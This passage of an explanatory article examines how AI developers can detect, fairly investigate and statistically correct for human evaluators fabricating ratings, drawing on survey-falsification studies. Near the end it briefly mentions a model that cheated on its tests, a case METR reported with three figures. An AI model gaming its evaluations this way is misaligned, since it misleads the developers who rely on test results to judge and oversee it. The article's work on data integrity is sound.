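| Flagged twice, partly the same cause | 144 | 245 | 37% |
| Flagged twice, the same cause | 171 | 466 | 27% |

In the fourth row, half of the honest people the first screen flagged also fail the second check. In the last row, the second check measures the same thing as the first in a different form, such as ratings per hour when the first screen used seconds per rating. It flags 95 percent of both groups again, so the second flag gives the developer no new evidence.

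The general rule uses odds, the number of fabricators divided by the number of honest people. If *d*₁ and *f*₁ are the shares of fabricators and honest people whom the first check flags, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ are the shares of those already flagged whom the second check also flags, then:

odds after both checks = odds before × (*d*₁/*f*₁) × (*d*₂/*f*₂)

It can be hard to spot when several flags share a cause. For example, if an evaluator's internet connection keeps failing, her browser may store her ratings and send them all when it reconnects. The log could then show a burst of ratings seconds apart and no opening times for the items, which look like two separate signs of fabrication. Flags from the same screen in successive months may also share a cause, since someone who reads quickly in May will read quickly in June.

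### How to investigate

Even with two unrelated checks, a quarter of the people flagged are honest, so the developer needs to investigate before it penalises anyone. It should first copy the logs, ratings, comments and the instructions that applied at the time, before telling anyone about the suspicion, because logs expire and people may alter records.

Detailed records also help to separate fabrication from poor work. Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *How Worried Should We Be?*, describe a national survey in Venezuela in 2016 and 2017 in which more than 650 of 1,500 interviews were cancelled and replaced. They used the auditors' notes and other quality-control data to classify 460 of the cancelled interviews as fabricated. The other 190 were probably real but poorly done, for example because the interviewer had misread the questions.

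The next step is to check more of the person's work, including items that no screen flagged. In Venezuela, 46 of the 79 interviewers fabricated interviews. On average, they submitted ten fake interviews and 21.5 real ones before the project removed them, and half completed at least five real interviews before their first fake. So neither a few genuine ratings from someone's first week nor one fabricated rating is enough to tell whether the rest are real. If someone has faked ten of 31 interviews, checking eight at random has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

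The investigator should also look for innocent explanations, starting with what the evaluator was told to do, because falsification means knowingly breaking the rules. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) reports a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Only 14 percent said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and only 13 percent said they never received tasks they lacked adequate training for. A third had a disability, which could also affect metadata, because dictation software may enter a whole comment at once, as pasting does.

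The developer should then show the evaluator the ratings in question and give her time to reply. She may offer an explanation that the developer can check, such as a page that crashed or an instruction from a project manager. Pausing her assignments in the meantime protects the data, but doing so without pay punishes her before anyone has reached a decision.

Someone outside the evaluator's chain of supervision should make that decision. A supervisor who set an impossible time limit has a reason to blame the evaluator, while one who approved her work has a reason to clear her. Auditors make mistakes too, so Castorena's team had a second person re-audit just over a third of the Venezuelan interviews.

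Finally, the developer should record whether it confirmed fabrication, found an honest error, cleared the person or left the case unresolved, much as the Census Bureau does after a reinterview. Suppose it investigates the 193 people who failed both unrelated checks, confirms fabrication in 90 cases, clears 40 people and can't resolve the other 63 cases. Between 47 and 79 percent of the flags were correct, depending on how many of the unresolved cases were fabrication. A developer that counted them all as fabrication would report 79 percent and trust its screens too much.

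DeMatteis and colleagues recommend personnel action, from a reprimand to dismissal, once an organisation has determined that someone falsified data. If a case remains unresolved, the developer can have the items rated again and check more of the person's future work, but it should still pay her.

DeMatteis and colleagues also quote Goldenring (2010), who says scientific misconduct proceedings treat researchers as "guilty until proven innocent" and defends this as a condition of belonging to the scientific community. That argument is much weaker for evaluators, who may have no contact with the people judging them and no published record to defend themselves with.

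### Should the developer explain its suspicions?

The main argument for secrecy is that cheats can avoid indicators they know about. This is why OpenAI's contractors who review work for signs of AI use must keep their reasons to themselves.

But an evaluator can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform justifies its silence about suspensions as a way to stop scammers. She objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people".

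Castorena and colleagues took a middle course by telling interviewers that they would record parts of each interview, but not which questions. They also showed interviewers the quality-control dashboard during training, and the interviewers knew that the project had removed others for cheating. More than half still fabricated interviews, so openness about monitoring didn't deter them. The monitoring was still useful despite this openness, since the auditors found 460 fabricated interviews, though nobody knows how many they missed.

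A developer could likewise publish the kinds of data it collects but keep its thresholds and test items secret. If it is considering a penalty, it should disclose the evidence for it. This may mean exposing a few hidden test items, but the developer can replace them. It can use evidence it won't reveal to choose what to check, but it shouldn't remove anyone on that evidence alone.

### Wrongful removals and appeals

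In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of data workers, 31 percent had been suspended at some point, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, so the figures don't represent all data workers. Platforms also suspend people for slow or inaccurate work, and the survey doesn't show how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

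One former Outlier worker described being suspended for violating "community guidelines". The reply from support looked like an automated template, and there was no formal way to appeal. The worker sent a farewell message to a manager, who got the account restored after three months. A worker who didn't know a sympathetic manager might never have got back in. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension, but the report doesn't include Outlier's side.

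Workers can also be suspended for reasons unrelated to their work. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*, hundreds of workers lost access from 16 May 2024, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system. A developer that treated past suspensions as evidence of dishonesty would probably misjudge these workers.

Clients can also reject work without suspending anyone. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a client on Mechanical Turk that posted more than 70,000 tasks, then rejected all the completed work without explanation. The platform's rules allowed the client to keep the work without paying. A client in that position gains from every false accusation, which is another reason to have someone else decide.

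None of these sources gives a rate of wrongful removal, and appeals alone aren't enough to calculate one. Suppose a platform removes 100 people, 20 appeal and 10 win. If the appeal decisions were correct, from 10 to 90 of the removals could have been wrong, because nobody reviewed the other 80. The platform could narrow this range by having a new investigator review a random sample of the 80 unappealed cases.

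### What fabrication does to an average

Suppose a share *b* of the ratings is fabricated. If the real ratings average *T* and the fabricated ones average *F*, the reported average is wrong by:

bias = *b* × (*F* − *T*)

Suppose a new model would win 49 percent of comparisons with an old one if every rating were genuine. Evaluators who click at random would choose the new model half the time, while those who always pick the longer answer would choose it 80 percent of the time, because the new model's answers are usually longer.

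| Share of ratings fabricated | Reported win rate: random clicks | Reported win rate: always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 49.2% | 55.2% |

Random clicking pulls the win rate towards 50 percent, which makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't change which model is ahead on average. If 20 percent of ratings are random, the better model's lead shrinks by a fifth, and the developer needs about 56 percent more comparisons to detect it. Always picking the longer answer is more harmful, since fabricating just over 3 percent of ratings this way is enough to make the worse model look better.

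DeMatteis and colleagues simulated a survey in which the true average income was $50,000. When 20 percent of the answers were fakes averaging $80,000, the survey's average rose to $56,000, as the formula predicts. Falsifying 1 percent of the answers hardly changed the average. The bias was the same whether a few interviewers did all the faking or many did a little each.

The margin of error depends on who faked the results, since fakes can cluster by person, as they can in an audit. With 100 interviews per interviewer, a correlation of only 0.01 between answers collected by the same person roughly doubles the variance of the average. The usual formula ignores this increase.

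Fake answers can also badly distort the data while leaving the average correct. In another example, DeMatteis and colleagues imagine 1,000 households in two groups, one that watches about four hours of television a day and one that watches about ten. Falsifiers enter a safe answer of about seven. If the groups are the same size, the average stays at seven, but when 10 percent of the answers are fake, the two peaks in the data disappear. Similarly, evaluators who give every answer a middling score could hide that one group of users loves a model's style and another hates it.

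### Evidence from real fakes

Schraepler and Wagner (2003), in *Identification, Characteristics and Impact of Faked Interviews in Surveys*, studied fabricated interviews in a German panel that returns to the same households every year. Most of the fakes were found when the next year's answers didn't match. The fabricated interviews made up only about 0.5 percent of the raw records, though 2.4 percent in one part of the panel, and had no effect on averages or proportions.

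The fakes were often poor. One interviewer invented answers for the same people two years running. Among real respondents, life satisfaction in one year correlated at 0.48 with life satisfaction the next. Among the 22 fakes, the correlation was slightly negative, but adding them to more than 1,500 real respondents left the overall figure at 0.48.

Estimates of relationships between several variables can be more vulnerable to fake records. DeMatteis and colleagues report that including 2.1 percent of fake records in a regression that predicted people's income cut the estimated effect of time spent in training by 40 percent. The 2003 paper calls such bias very rare, but the abstract of the later version, *Characteristics and impact of faked interviews in surveys*, says it "may be a serious bias".

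One reason is that errors in an explanatory variable weaken its apparent effect. In a simple regression, if the errors are unrelated to the true values, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by:

λ = σ² / (σ² + σ*ₑ*²)

Here σ² is the variance of the true values and σ*ₑ*² is the variance of the errors. Suppose a developer uses evaluators' accuracy scores to predict which answers users will prefer. If fabrication adds errors whose variance is a quarter of the true scores' variance, the estimated effect of accuracy will be only 80 percent of its true size.

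The Venezuelan survey is a much harder test because it had so many fakes. Castorena and colleagues matched 420 of the fabricated interviews to real ones with people of the same sex and age group in the same area. They then compared the final data with a version in which the fakes replaced their matches and made up 28 percent of the interviews.

| What they compared | Effect of including the fakes |
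|---|---|
| Averages for 113 opinion questions | Up to 13% differed significantly, depending on the statistical correction |
| Conclusions about change since 2014 | 7 of 49 changed |
| Regressions predicting support for democracy and political tolerance | No coefficient differed significantly |

All seven changed conclusions involved results close to the threshold for statistical significance. One predictor in each regression also crossed that threshold, although its coefficient did not change significantly. A survey in Peru with 116 probable fakes gave similar results.

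The damage was limited because the interviewers seem to have known how real people answer, probably from the real interviews they had done. When Castorena and colleagues replaced the fakes with random answers, the averages differed significantly from those of the matched real interviews on at least 68 percent of the questions. With the actual fakes, they differed on between 12 and 49 percent.

These results are reassuring for research on broad political attitudes, but less so for AI evaluations. Castorena and colleagues warn that fakes could change conclusions about small effects and fine-grained comparisons, and AI developers often compare models that are nearly equal. An evaluator may also have little idea how her colleagues would judge a new model. The study probably understates the damage somewhat, because its "clean" data would still include any fakes that fooled the auditors.

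### Repairing the data

Deleting fabricated ratings can skew the remaining data, because people don't fake work at random. In a Venezuelan survey, men aged 46 to 55 made up 13.6 percent of the fabricated responses but only 8.5 percent of the final sample, probably because they were hard to find at home. Deleting the fabricated responses without replacing them would have left too few of these men.

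The same can happen with long answers. Suppose a new model wins 60 percent of 1,000 comparisons between short answers and 40 percent of 1,000 between long ones, so its true win rate is 50 percent. Evaluators click at random on 400 of the long comparisons because the answers take too long to read.

| What the developer does | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves the fakes in | 52.0% |
| Deletes them | 52.5% |
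| Deletes them and gives the remaining long comparisons more weight | 50.0% |
| Has other people redo them | 50.0% |

Deleting the fakes makes the result slightly less accurate, because short answers, on which the new model does well, then make up a larger share of the data. The developer can correct this by counting each of the 600 remaining long comparisons as 1,000/600, or 1.67, comparisons. This works only if the deleted comparisons, done honestly, would have gone the same way as the remaining long ones. If evaluators faked the longest ones, and the new model does worst on those, the reweighted result will still overstate the new model's performance.

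Redoing the work avoids that assumption and gives a smaller margin of error, 2.1 percentage points compared with 2.5 for reweighting. But the developer has to pay for another 400 careful ratings, and has to find the fakes while the work can still be repeated. Castorena and colleagues could replace interviews because they audited every one while the survey was still running, and the replacements came 39 days later on average. Ratings are usually easier to redo than interviews, since the text of two answers doesn't change, but a red-team test may be impossible to repeat once the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

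The developer also has to decide how much of a fabricator's work to discard. Deleting everything by an interviewer with ten fakes and 21 real interviews would lose about two real interviews for each fake. That may still be the best choice if nobody can tell the fakes from the real interviews. Whoever decides shouldn't see which model the ratings favoured, because they could easily find reasons to exclude ratings that favour a model they don't want to win.

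For unresolved cases, the fairest approach is to report the result with and without the suspect work, as METR did when it published three figures for a model that cheated on its tests. Suppose a new model wins 51 percent of 9,700 undisputed comparisons and another 300 are suspect. The new model's overall win rate is 49.5 percent if all 300 should have gone to the old model, and 52.5 percent if they should all have gone to the new one. Because that range includes 50 percent, the developer can't confidently call the new model better, however small the ordinary margin of error is.

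Some fakes may remain after the known ones are removed, but a random audit that finds none puts an upper limit on their share. If that limit is 1 percent, the remaining fakes could shift the win rate in a close contest by at most about half a percentage point, even if they all favoured the same model.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

DeMatteis and colleagues recommend that survey organisations document how they look for falsification and how it affects the quality of their data. They also encourage organisations to publish their failures as well as their successes, anonymously if necessary. Professional codes are less demanding. Of the 14 that DeMatteis and colleagues reviewed, five explicitly forbid fabrication, but none seems to require researchers to protect their data from misconduct by others on their team.

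An AI developer that relies on human ratings or red-team findings could disclose the following without naming anyone:

- how many people did the work, how many pieces of work the developer checked, and how many of those it chose at random
- what each check involved, and how often it misses fabrication or flags honest work, if the developer knows
- how many cases it confirmed, cleared and left unresolved
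- whether it deleted, redid or reweighted the affected work, and whether the people who decided could see which result the work favoured
- the main result with and without the suspect work
- how many people it removed, how many appealed and how many it reinstated

Reporting the number of checks is essential, because "We found no fabrication" could mean that 300 random checks found nothing or that nobody checked. Without that number, a developer that audits carefully and reports six fakes will look worse than one that never checked.
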